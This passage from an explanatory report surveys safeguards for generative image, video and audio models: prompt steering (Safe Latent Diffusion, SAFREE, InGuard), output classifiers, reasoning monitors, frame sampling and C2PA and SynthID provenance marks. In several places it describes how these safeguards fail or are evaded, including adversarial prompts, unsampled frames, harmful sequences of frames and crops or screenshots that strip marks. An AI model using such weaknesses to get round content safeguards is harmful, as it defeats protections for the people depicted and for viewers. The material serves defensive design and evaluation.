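Steering instead adjusts the model's predictions while it works on a request, without changing its weights. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version, which extended a technique that most diffusion services already used to make pictures follow their prompts.

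In the ordinary technique, the model makes two predictions of the noise at each denoising step, ε_p with the prompt and ε_0 without it. The service exaggerates the difference between them:

ε = ε_0 + s·(ε_p − ε_0)

The number s, often around 7.5, sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, ε_u, for a written list of unwanted subjects such as violence, nudity and weapons. The formula becomes

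ε = ε_0 + s·(ε_p − ε_0 − γ), where γ = μ·(ε_u − ε_0)

The safety term γ pushes the picture away from the unwanted subjects. To change as little of the picture as possible, the method calculates the multiplier μ separately for each number in the latent. Where the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the unwanted subjects by a set margin or more, μ is zero and the step goes ahead as usual. Elsewhere μ can rise to 1.

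Suppose that for one number in the latent, the model predicts 0.1 without a prompt, 0.3 with the user's prompt and 0.4 with the unwanted list. With s at 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.6. If μ is 1, then γ is 0.3 and the result is 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.65, so the safety term has reversed the direction of the correction.

The method usually makes no corrections in the first few steps, so that the overall composition stays close to what the user would otherwise have got. It also keeps a running average of recent corrections and uses it to strengthen the correction in parts of the picture that keep moving towards something unwanted.

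Schramowski and colleagues tested four strengths of steering on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using real users' prompts that were likely to produce inappropriate pictures. A tool for scoring abusive text rated only 1.5% of these prompts toxic, so a check on their wording alone would have missed nearly all of them. According to two image classifiers, 39% of the pictures made without steering were inappropriate. The weakest setting reduced this to 29%, the medium one to 19%, the strong one to 13% and the maximum to 9%. The classifiers wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless pictures, so few of the pictures still flagged at the maximum setting may really have been inappropriate.

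A host could choose the strength according to the user's age. For a prompt that would otherwise produce nudity, the medium setting might add a bikini, and the stronger ones something more like a dress. An adult artist might object to either, but the strongest setting would suit a children's app.

Steering works only if the model has learned what the unwanted subject looks like, so Schramowski and colleagues advised developers not to remove all inappropriate material from the training data. Some filtering was still useful in their experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where filtering and steering together worked better than either alone. The filtered model had evidently still learned enough about nudity to be steered away from it.

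Steering was much less effective against deliberate attacks. When Yoon and colleagues used the maximum setting, the model still produced nudity for 74% of one set of adversarial prompts and 84% of another, compared with 99% and 96% without steering. The third prediction also slowed generation to 9.8 seconds per picture, compared with about 6.8 seconds for models with edited weights, which need only the usual two predictions.

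### Removing unsafe directions from the prompt

The generator's text encoder turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings of words with related meanings tend to point in similar directions. SAFREE, the method that Yoon and colleagues proposed, removes unsafe directions from the embeddings before the generator uses them.

It begins with a list of phrases for an unwanted subject. Their embeddings form the columns of a matrix C, and all the directions that combinations of these columns can produce make up the unsafe subspace. For any embedding p, the part that lies within this subspace is

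P·p, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

and p − P·p is the part that remains after removing it. In a simplified case with only two numbers per word, suppose the unsafe direction is horizontal. A word at (3, 4) would then move to (0, 4), losing its unsafe component and keeping the rest.

Doing this to every word would damage harmless prompts, so SAFREE first looks for the words that make a prompt unsafe. It leaves out one word at a time, averages the embeddings of the others, and measures how far that average lies from the unsafe subspace. If the distance is more than 1% above the average distance for the other words, the omitted word was probably pulling the prompt towards the unsafe subspace, and SAFREE marks it.

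SAFREE then removes the unsafe part of each marked word's embedding. A second projection keeps the result within the range of meanings in the original prompt, because replacing a word with something unrelated can degrade the image. The more the embeddings change, the more denoising steps use the altered version.

On the two adversarial sets, SAFREE reduced the share of prompts that produced nudity to 38% and 59%. These shares were much lower than Safe Latent Diffusion's, and SAFREE ran at about the same speed. It also worked on newer models without retraining. On Stable Diffusion 3, it lowered the share for the first set from 72% to 27%.

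Yoon and colleagues also tested SAFREE on video, using 296 prompts and having GPT-4o judge 16 frames from each result. With the CogVideoX model, SAFREE reduced the share of videos judged unsafe from 76% to 30% for sexual prompts, but only from 80% to 59% for violent ones, so a host could not rely on it alone.

SAFREE's processing also adds time to harmless requests. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that delay by training a correction in advance and adding it to the start of the prompt's embedding. A small classifier scores the prompt's risk from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies the correction by that score, so a prompt about a teapot is almost unchanged. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, the average share of unsafe pictures fell from 38.2% to 2.4%, and each picture still took 0.58 seconds. However, newer generators use quite different text encoders.

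### InGuard

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in one system. It grades each prompt, steers the risky ones, and checks every picture about halfway through generation. The Alibaba researchers tested it on five recent models with public weights.

Many prompt filters use their own small language model to interpret the text. InGuard instead reuses the embeddings from the generator's text encoder, which is usually much larger. It averages them and passes the result to a small network, which grades the prompt for sexual content and gore and looks for five protected cartoon characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. This network has 6 to 16 million parameters (learned numbers) and wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts. A separate text classifier, tested for comparison, has 282 million parameters and wrongly flagged 8.0%.

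InGuard blocks the worst prompts, steers the risky ones and leaves the rest alone. The cut-off for blocking depends on the generator. With Z-Image-Turbo, it blocked sexual prompts only at the most explicit of six levels and tried to steer those at the two levels below. With Qwen-Image-2512, it blocked every gory prompt that would otherwise have qualified for steering.

The steering method, called SAGE, resembles SAFREE but has no sharp cut-off between words that it changes and words that it leaves alone. It calculates

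new embedding = (1 − g)·original + g·projected

where "projected" is the version without its unsafe part. The weight g is one half for a word exactly at the cut-off. It rises towards 1 for words that seem more dangerous and falls towards 0 for safer ones, so a small error in measuring a word's risk makes only a small difference. SAGE also removes only the directions that match the prompt's grades. If the classifier flags a prompt only for Elsa, SAGE does not move it away from blood as well.

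SAGE turned between 29.9% and 67.6% of unsafe results into safe ones, depending on the generator. SAFREE converted 21.4% to 58.2% on the same prompts and altered more pictures that were already acceptable. These figures measure only whether the unsafe content disappeared, so a picture could pass even if it had lost other things the user wanted.

### Stopping generation midway

Because steering often fails, InGuard also checks the image while it is being generated. It examines an estimate of the final latent rather than the current noisy one.

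The estimate comes from the mixing recipe for flow models, with time reversed so that t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the clean latent. If x_0 is the noise and x_1 the clean latent, then

x_t = t·x_1 + (1 − t)·x_0

The direction from noise to picture is v = x_1 − x_0. Substituting this into the first equation and rearranging gives

x_1 = x_t + (1 − t)·v

Suppose one number in the latent starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8. Halfway through, it is 0.2 and v is 1.2, so the formula gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, the final value. In a real run, the estimate is approximate because the model has to predict v. The model makes that prediction anyway to take the next step, so the estimate needs only a little extra arithmetic. In one nine-step example, the estimate showed a recognisable scene by the third or fourth step, when the latent itself still looked like static.

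Wang and colleagues adapted an ordinary classifier to work on latents. They first trained it to produce the same internal responses to a compressed photograph as the original classifier produced to the uncompressed version. They then trained it on latents from generation runs, labelled for sexual content, gore and the five characters. A host would have to repeat at least part of this work for each new generator, because different models can use different kinds of latent.

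The system checked after four of nine denoising steps, five of ten or nine of twenty, depending on the generator. On a measure that combines precision and recall, this check scored only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than a similar classifier on the finished picture. Stopping a run at that point avoided 50% to 55.6% of the steps.

The saving across a whole service would be much smaller. If the check stopped 1% of runs midway, it would avoid only about 0.5% of denoising, and the classifier would still run on every picture. The check would save much more during an attack, when a large share of requests might violate policy. It could also be more useful for video, because each run takes far more computing, but the researchers have not tested InGuard on video.

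### How InGuard compared with outside checks

Wang and colleagues compared the complete system with a text classifier before generation and an image classifier afterwards. Without safeguards, roughly half of the pictures generated from their 10,000 prompts were unsafe. In the table, a request counts as safe if the system blocked it or released a safe picture. An acceptable request counts as disturbed if the system blocked it or noticeably changed its meaning.

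| Generator | Safe, outside checks | Safe, InGuard | Acceptable requests disturbed, outside checks | Acceptable requests disturbed, InGuard | Unsafe results made safe by steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% | 55.9% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% | 67.6% |
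| InternVL-U | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 54.1% |

InGuard was clearly safer only with FLUX.2. Its main advantage was that it interfered with far fewer acceptable requests. It still relied heavily on blocking, especially with HunyuanImage, where steering alone fixed fewer than a third of the unsafe results.

This advantage may not come entirely from working inside the model. The outside system blocked sexual prompts from the third risk level upwards, while InGuard blocked them only at the fifth and left the rest to later stages. An outside system with a more lenient prompt check might also have interfered with fewer requests, because its image classifier could still have caught the unsafe pictures.

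The disturbance figures also leave out an important group, risky prompts that happened to produce an acceptable picture. With the settings in this test, InGuard's prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of all requests whose picture would have been safe without safeguards. Many of these pictures may still have been fine after steering, but the table does not show how many.

Wang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and the training and test prompts came from the same process. One multimodal model, Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled the prompts and judged the pictures, so a systematic error by the model could affect both training and testing. A manual audit of about 1,000 pictures found its labels more than 98% accurate, which makes a large error less likely.

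The tests of SAGE did not measure how long requests took. SAGE finds risky words by encoding the prompt again for each word it tests, and the figure for saved steps excludes that work. The tests covered only three kinds of content, and the researchers left resistance to prompts written to defeat the system for future work.

Some harms would be difficult to add to these safeguards. A short phrase is enough to describe nudity or blood, but no direction in the embeddings separates an arrest that never happened from a real one.

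InGuard does not check the finished picture. A host that relied on the halfway check alone would save some computing but could miss anything that became visible only in the later steps. Checking both halfway through and at the end would be safer.

### Changing the request before drawing it

A language model can also plan the picture and change the request where necessary, as in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI calls its training method for this "safe completions".

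This allows more sensible changes than removing a direction from an embedding. If a teacher asks for a gory battlefield for a history poster, steering the embedding might remove the blood but leave soldiers lying in strange positions for no visible reason. A language model could instead plan a distant view of the battle, with smoke and broken equipment, which would still suit the poster.

In OpenAI's April 2026 test, 6.7% of the images made in thinking mode broke its rules, against 22.0% in instant mode. That reduction of about 70% is slightly larger than SAGE achieved with any of the five generators. But the prompts, models and graders were different, so this is only weak evidence that planning works better than steering. The test also counted any picture that broke no rule as a success. OpenAI did not report how often the altered pictures were useful, or how often thinking mode changed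 requests that were already acceptable.

### Whether to tell the user

As with rewritten prompts, users may not know that the service has changed their picture. Suppose a nurse asks for a picture of a severe pressure sore for a training leaflet, and the service turns it into slightly reddened skin. If the service had refused, the nurse would have been annoyed but would have looked elsewhere. Instead, the nurse might use the altered picture in the leaflet, and new staff might learn the wrong signs of a severe sore.

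Silent changes also hide the provider's policy. If a service softened every picture of a protest, users might think the model was bad at drawing crowds and not realise that the company had decided what they could see. Schramowski and colleagues recognised that others could use techniques like theirs for censorship, and strongly urged anyone using Safe Latent Diffusion to state openly which content it suppresses.

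The main argument for altering pictures, which Wang and colleagues make for InGuard, is that many requests need only a small change and refusing them outright helps nobody. This is a good reason to change the picture, but not to hide the change. A service can deliver the safer picture with a short note such as "we reduced the injuries in this image", so that the nurse would know not to use it.

Such notes need not help people probe a provider's safeguards much more than refusals do. People already learn from a refusal that they have reached a limit, and a note can name the general subject without identifying the words that caused the change. For the most serious categories, such as CSAM, the service should refuse anyway, so no note is needed.

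A language model that changes a request can easily add a note, because it already writes to the user in the chat. The April system card for Images 2.0 does not specify whether ChatGPT adds such notes. A service using InGuard can detect when it has steered a prompt, so it could show a note each time. Deciding when to show one is harder with Safe Latent Diffusion, which runs on every request and often changes very little. A provider could add up the size of the safety term over the whole run and show a note only when the total was large, but it would have to test whether that total matched changes people could see.

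## Checks on the finished image, video or sound

An output check examines the file the model produced before the user receives it. Earlier checks examine either the prompt, which leaves many details unspecified, or a half-finished latent.

By OpenAI's counts for Images 2.0, the prompt layer alone would have let through 156 violative pictures in instant mode and 242 in thinking mode. Adding the image layer cut those numbers to 27 and 58, respectively.

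Output checks can also add very little when the input checks already stop almost everything. OpenAI tested the first Sora on roughly 200 samples of prohibited nudity and suggestive content. It reports that the input checks stopped 97.25% of them and that adding the output checks raised this to 97.59%, a difference of about one sample.

### What the picture leaves out

Suppose the councillor request passes the input checks, and the model draws the councillor in handcuffs between two police officers. The picture contains no nudity, blood or extremist symbols, and nothing in it shows that he is a real local politician or that the user plans to post it as news. A check that receives only the picture would probably let it through.

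OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2024, giving the example of a protest scene that a film-maker could use legitimately but someone else could present as a real current event. The company considered it neither practical nor advisable to prevent all content that is harmful only in some contexts.

The picture does provide some evidence that the prompt lacks. It shows whether the result looks like a press photograph or a cartoon, which greatly affects how likely it is to deceive people. It also shows whether the model has added something like a news banner with the councillor's name.

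A host can learn more by checking the result together with the request. For example, it could use face-comparison software to establish that a man shown in handcuffs is the man in the uploaded photo, without identifying him or searching a database of faces. This would let the host enforce a rule against realistic arrest scenes with people from uploaded photos. The rule would also stop a man from making a joke birthday card that shows him under arrest, because the files do not show who uploaded them. OpenAI does not specify whether its Images 2.5 monitor receives the prompt again when it checks the finished picture.

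### From stored concepts to trained classifiers

Stable Diffusion came with an early output check. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP as the checker's parent model. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures and converts both pictures and phrases into embeddings, which point in similar directions when the phrase describes the picture well.

The checker uses this to compare each new picture with a stored list of unwanted concepts. For a picture embedding a and a concept embedding b, it calculates

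similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If each embedding had only two numbers, a picture at (3, 4) and a concept at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The checker blocks the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

A developer can add a concept to such a checker without collecting example pictures. However, one embedding summarises the whole picture, so a small prohibited detail may barely change it. The checker also passes any picture that does not resemble a stored concept.

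A classifier learns to score pictures by training on examples that people have labelled as acceptable or against the rules. If the examples include both surgical photographs and gore, it can learn to tell them apart better than a check that only measures a picture's similarity to the word "blood". It may still do badly on pictures unlike its examples, so a host needs to retest it when a new generator produces styles that the old one could not.

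Developers who build their own services can use OpenAI's free moderation model to check outputs for sexual content, violence and self-harm. It returns a yes-or-no flag and a score, so they can accept OpenAI's threshold or choose their own. But OpenAI publishes accuracy figures only for text, so developers have to measure the model's accuracy on pictures themselves. The model does not check images for hateful wording, but a developer could extract the words from a generated poster with text-recognition software and submit them as text.

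### Classifiers for child sexual abuse material

Developers build CSAM classifiers in two main ways, according to Tech Policy Press. Some train a model on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids training on material that is illegal to possess in most cases. This combination can miss abuse images if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A model trained on real cases can learn other signs of abuse. Companies choosing a classifier usually cannot find out which method it uses.

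The software company Hive offers a classifier, developed with Thorn, that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Hive says the classifier converts an image or video into an embedding, permanently deletes the original, and classifies the embedding. Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference* gives an example result with scores of 0.98 for CSAM, 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for everything else. The separate pornography score is important because a host may want to block both but report only CSAM to the authorities.

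These classifiers may do worse on drawings or synthetic images if they were trained mostly on photographs. OpenAI designed its November 2026 classifier to detect AI-generated abuse material too, and to indicate when material may be AI-generated. That indication is more useful for uploads than for output checks, because a host already knows that its own model made the output. Newsroom America reports that SafetyKit, an early tester, found the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At another tester, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

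Independent testing is difficult because few organisations are allowed to hold the test images. Rodriguez and colleagues describe how the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. Tech Policy Press proposes that a trusted body keep a secure test set and run developers' classifiers on it. The developers would receive results broken down by content type and demographic group without handling the images. Hosts could then compare classifiers before choosing one.

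As with hash matches, a person should confirm a high score before the host accuses anyone. To get OpenAI's classifier, an organisation must have a way to review flagged material and report it to the National Center, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). A host can block the picture at once and let a trained reviewer decide whether to report it.

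### Reasoning monitors

A reasoning monitor takes a picture and a written policy as input. It converts patches of the picture into embeddings that a language model can process together with the text, then reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict. Suppose a policy allows wounds in medical illustrations but forbids them in pictures meant to shock. A simple gore classifier might give both a high score, but a reasoning monitor can take into account the anatomical labels and plain background in the medical picture.

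In principle, a host can change what the monitor blocks by editing the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) scored image safety models under five different policies to test whether the models can adapt to such changes. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Lowest score under any policy | Highest score under any policy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0 | 100 | 22.73 |
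| ShieldGemma2 | 5.63 | 51.06 | 27.50 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 16.67 | 66.13 | 44.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general-purpose) | 20.59 | 70.87 | 48.68 |
| The researchers' best model | 23.08 | 72.58 | 49.43 |

Llama Guard scored 100 under one policy and 0 under three others, as might be expected of a model that gives much the same answers whatever the policy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, did better than every existing safety model in the test. Training a model on one fixed policy may therefore make it worse at applying a different one. For example, the safety model QwenGuard rejected content that the policy in force allowed.

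Several of these models are small, and a large monitor may well adapt better. But a host should repeat its tests after editing its policy rather than assume that the monitor follows the new wording.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model that judges content against whatever policy a developer supplies. A dedicated classifier may perform better than it on complex risks, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. To save time and computing power, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content goes to Safety Reasoner, its internal version of the model.

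In some cases the company runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users do not have to wait, and steps in if the tool finds something unsafe. This approach is poorly suited to generated images, because a user can save one within seconds.

### Pictures that carry information

A nudity or gore classifier would not flag a diagram of how to make a toxin. To detect the danger, a check has to read the text, interpret the arrows connecting it and apply some knowledge of biology.

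OpenAI's monitor for Images 2.0 applies its biological-risk policy for images to everything that enters or leaves the image generator. Checking inputs matters because a user might upload a dangerous diagram for editing. If the monitor detects a violation in any image, generation stops.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category and reports that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text-based systems for biological risk. It gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell how many dangerous diagrams would get through. Precision is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 772 images were acceptable. A test of this size could have given a fairly exact answer. If the monitor had caught 90% of 772 images that broke the rules, the margin of error would have been only about two percentage points either way.

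The hardest cases are probably diagrams that look dangerous but contain errors, and accurate diagrams that belong in an ordinary textbook. A monitor that cannot judge accuracy can block every plausible-looking diagram, but it will then refuse some requests from biology teachers.

### How Sora 2 checked video

A finished video contains hundreds of frames as well as speech and other sounds. OpenAI divided Sora 2's output into parts that existing safety models could process.

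OpenAI checked video frames, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene. A description can connect events that happen several seconds apart, but a check that uses only the description will miss any detail it omits.

Checking every frame takes a lot of computing, so services usually check a sample. Suppose a violation lasts d seconds and the service checks one frame every T seconds. If the violation can start at any moment, the chance that at least one checked frame falls within it is

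d / T, up to a maximum of 1

A service that checks one frame per second of video will miss a violation lasting 0.2 seconds 80% of the time. Viewers might barely notice such a short violation, but anyone can pause the video and save the frame. A single frame is enough to cause serious harm if it shows a real person nude.

Checking a video's frames more often catches more short violations but also raises the chance of wrongly blocking an acceptable video. The table shows this effect for a 20-second video at 30 frames per second, using a hypothetical classifier that recognises every violating frame and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable ones. Its errors are independent from frame to frame.

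| Frames checked per second | Frames checked in total | 0.2-second violations missed | Acceptable videos blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 40 | 60% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 100 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 0% | 45.1% |

The last column overstates the problem because neighbouring frames look alike, so a classifier tends to make the same mistake on all of them. For the same reason, checking three similar frames gives much less protection than three independent checks would.

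OpenAI says that for the first Sora, its child-safety classifiers checked two frames per second and its system for deceptive election content checked one. The difference makes sense because a deceptive scene usually has to last a few seconds to be convincing. OpenAI has not published the rate for Sora 2. A service could also use lightweight software to find cuts and sudden changes, then check extra frames around them.

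A service may fail to act on a frame that breaks its rules even when that frame is in the sample. If a model evaluates all the sampled frames together, one short segment may have little effect on its output, according to *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025). A service can avoid this by scoring each frame separately and blocking the video if any score is too high.

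Scoring each frame separately does not help when the harm depends on the order of events. Suppose a fake video shows a builder handing a councillor an envelope of cash, which looks like a bribe. If the same frames are played in reverse, the councillor appears to hand the money back. The highest frame score is the same in both versions, so a check based on it cannot tell them apart.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, tested a word filter and a frame checker on videos from models with public weights. The checker examined eight of each video's 97 frames. On prompts for harmful sequences of actions, about one in eight generations produced a harmful video that passed both checks. About a third of these videos contained an unsafe frame that the checker had not sampled. In the rest, every frame passed, and only the sequence was harmful.

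When 110 participants judged the videos that had passed the frame checker, they chose to block 70.6% of them, but only 16.0% of the versions with shuffled frames. Replacing the frame checker with a more capable model still missed most of the videos in which every frame had passed. An experimental detector that took account of frame order did better, ranking a harmful video above its shuffled version about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cao and colleagues did not test a commercial service, so the results do not show whether Sora 2's scene descriptions and monitor would have caught these videos.

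Image services now face a small version of the same problem, because OpenAI's Images 2.6 can also make GIFs. A short GIF has so few frames that a service can probably check them all, but it would still need to consider their order.

### What a transcript cannot show

A transcript lets a service reuse its text classifiers on speech. The transcript can reveal a threat, a racist insult or encouragement to self-harm if the speech-recognition software gets the words right.

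But a transcript leaves out who seems to be speaking. If the fake councillor says "I took the money", the words could come from any crime drama. The harm comes from hearing them in what sounds like the real man's voice. A transcript also leaves out tone, so "see you at home tonight" reads the same whether the speaker sounds friendly or menacing. It may also omit screams or gunshots.

Software can compare voices much as it compares faces, by converting each recording into an embedding and measuring how similar the embeddings are. A host could use this to protect people who have registered their voices, for example through Sora's characters feature. The host could not recognise an imitation of a councillor unless it had a sample of the councillor's voice, such as one uploaded by the user.

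Music needs different checks because a familiar tune may have no words. Audio fingerprinting, which matches patterns of frequencies over time, is good at finding copies of a known recording. A newly generated performance of the same song has different patterns, so the service would have to compare melodies. It would also have to decide how much similarity to allow, since many legitimate songs resemble one another.

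For Sora 2, OpenAI describes systems that detect and stop prompts for music imitating living artists or existing works, but does not mention a check on the finished melody. A prompt check would miss a recognisable tune that the user had not asked for. OpenAI also accepted takedown requests from creators and admitted that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio.

### What the user learns after a block

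When an output check blocks a picture, the user has already waited for it but can't see what was wrong. Suppose a midwife asks for a drawing for a breastfeeding leaflet and receives only the message "this request may violate our policies". She can't tell whether to change the wording, remove a reference photo or try again. Her wording may have been fine, because the model could have added the detail that caused the block. She may also feel accused of wrongdoing.

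A more specific message would help her, but it would also help someone looking for gaps in the filter. According to OpenAI, testers of the first Sora learned over many attempts which kinds of prompts and words triggered the safeguards. Exact scores would be especially useful to someone probing the filter, who could see whether each change had brought the request closer to passing.

Tech Policy Press argues that relying only on secrecy about how well child-safety classifiers work does more harm than good, because adversaries find weaknesses anyway. This is a strong argument for publishing overall accuracy, but a weaker one for giving immediate feedback on each attempt, which can save an attacker a lot of work.

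As with notes about altered pictures, the service can name the general subject in its message without revealing the exact trigger, and it can also name the stage that blocked the request. The message to the midwife could read, "We made a picture but did not show it because it appeared to contain nudity. Your wording may not be the cause." The API error about the aerobics picture came close to this. The service could also offer a review by a person, which would help the midwife more than an explanation would.

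When the service blocks a picture, it could automatically make a second one and show a message only if it blocks that one too. This would spare honest users some needless refusals, but it would give a violative request another chance to succeed. In the instant-mode test of Images 2.0, the image layer missed 27 of the 156 violative pictures that had passed the prompt layer, or 17%. If the service had retried the 129 it caught and, in the worst case, every new picture had also been violative, about 22 more would have got through at the same miss rate. This would have raised the share of attempts that ended in an undetected violative picture from 0.87% to about 1.6%, which is a good reason not to retry in the most serious categories.

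Services can use the message to try to change the behaviour of users who seek child sexual abuse material. In November 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT warnings that interrupt such attempts, explain the consequences and direct people to specialist help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while keeping the specialist support available. A false alarm here harms an innocent user much more than a missing picture would, because they lose the conversation and a day's access.

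## After release: marking, monitoring, enforcement and repair

A host cannot block a picture after the user has downloaded it. But if the host marked the file before delivery, other people may be able to tell that AI made the picture. The host can also find misuse in the account's history that no single request revealed, and it can use each picture that the earlier checks missed to improve them.

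### Signed metadata

Images from ChatGPT and OpenAI's API now come with two provenance marks. The first, Content Credentials, is a metadata record of which tool made or edited the image and when. It follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard for real photographs.

The record is hard to forge because OpenAI signs it. In outline, software calculates a hash of the picture, puts it in the record and signs the record with a private key that OpenAI keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate shows whose key it is. If someone later alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the record, and if they alter the record, the signature check fails.

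Removing the record, however, takes no skill. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploading, downloading, resizing or converting a file can remove it. Taking a screenshot also loses the record, because it creates a new file without it. People often do these things without meaning to hide anything, so a missing record is very weak evidence that a picture is real.

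### Invisible watermarks

The second mark is SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind that alters the picture itself. Google trained two neural networks together, one to make changes too small for people to notice and the other to detect them.

An older and simpler method shows how software can hide a signal in a whole picture and read it back. The host keeps a secret pattern w, which assigns +1 or −1 at random to each pixel, and adds it to the picture's brightness values. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, each pixel changes by one level. To look for the mark in a picture y with N pixels, the detector subtracts the average brightness ȳ and calculates

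score = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ·(yᵢ − ȳ)

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, so the score is close to 0. The hidden pattern in a marked picture adds wᵢ × wᵢ = 1 at every pixel, which raises the score to about 1.

Chance also moves the score by about 50/√N for a picture of N pixels, if brightness typically varies by 50 levels. For a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels that is only 0.05, so a score of 1 is unmistakable. For a crop of 100 by 100 pixels it is 0.5, and about one unmarked picture in 44 would score 1 or more by chance. Heavy cropping therefore makes a watermark unreadable, even though every remaining pixel contains its part of the pattern. After resizing, the detector can no longer line up the pattern with the pixels. Trained networks can learn to cope with some of these changes.

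### Why OpenAI uses both marks

Metadata holds much more information than a watermark but is less likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. By April 2026, Images 2.0 also had an invisible watermark, which OpenAI checked with internal tools. In May, the company adopted the SynthID watermark for images and opened a public page where anyone can check a file. It extended both to audio in July.

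The same action can damage both marks. A screenshot always removes the metadata, and OpenAI says screenshots, cropping, added noise and conversion to JPEG can make signals in images harder to detect. Someone who crops a screenshot and posts it on a site that compresses uploads could destroy both marks without meaning to.

OpenAI's help page gives no survival rates for images or audio, so it is hard to judge how often this happens. It does give detection rates for textGrain, the separate watermark that OpenAI uses for text in the EU. Before OpenAI strengthened textGrain for the languages where detection was weaker, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake caught the watermark in 69.0% of Spanish samples but only 42.2% of Romanian ones. These figures are a poor guide to how well SynthID works on pictures, because an image has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does.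 OpenAI could measure survival for images by posting marked pictures to the main social networks, downloading them and counting how many still carry a detectable mark.

Suppose a local newspaper receives the fake picture of the councillor's arrest. OpenAI's page should find both marks in the original file, but it may find nothing in a cropped screenshot that has been through two messaging apps. OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* warns that finding nothing does not rule out OpenAI's tools. Nor does it rule out another company's tools.

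A positive result can also mislead. If the councillor really had been arrested, an ally could use ChatGPT to brighten a genuine press photo, then point to the watermark as proof that the picture was fake. OpenAI says a signal shows only that its tools probably processed the file, not how much they changed it. If Content Credentials were still attached, they might clear this up by recording an edit.

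The marks contain nothing about the user or the prompt, so the newspaper could learn that the picture came from OpenAI but would have to ask the company or the police who made it.

### The EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those on the market before August. The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

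The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the marking duty, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, a provider that marks its pictures but gives people no way to detect the marks does not comply. A video with sound needs marks on both the video and the audio. Providers outside the EU must also comply if people use their output in the EU, unless they could not have foreseen that use.

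The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. "Reliable" refers to accuracy under normal conditions, and "robust" to accuracy after common alterations and deliberate attacks. The definitions don't include a minimum detection rate, so a provider and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a mark that survives half of all reposts is good enough.

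In principle, one marking technique is enough if it meets all the requirements, but Faegre Drinker (2026) note that the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, generally requires several layers of marking. Metadata alone seems unlikely to count as robust for ordinary pictures because it is so easily lost.

Minor edits are exempt from marking. The guidelines list slight brightening, red-eye removal and blurring a face as examples, whereas inserting people or objects that change a picture's meaning requires a mark. A service could brighten the councillor's photo without marking it, but would have to mark it if it added the police officers. The exemption would also help with the problem of the genuine press photo, but only if providers left lightly edited photos unmarked.

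The biggest gap is that the Act doesn't require companies that merely distribute AI pictures to preserve the marks, although the Commission encourages social networks and search engines to do so. A machine-readable mark also doesn't give viewers a visible label. A separate rule requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes, but exempts purely personal use.

### Reviewing accounts after delivery

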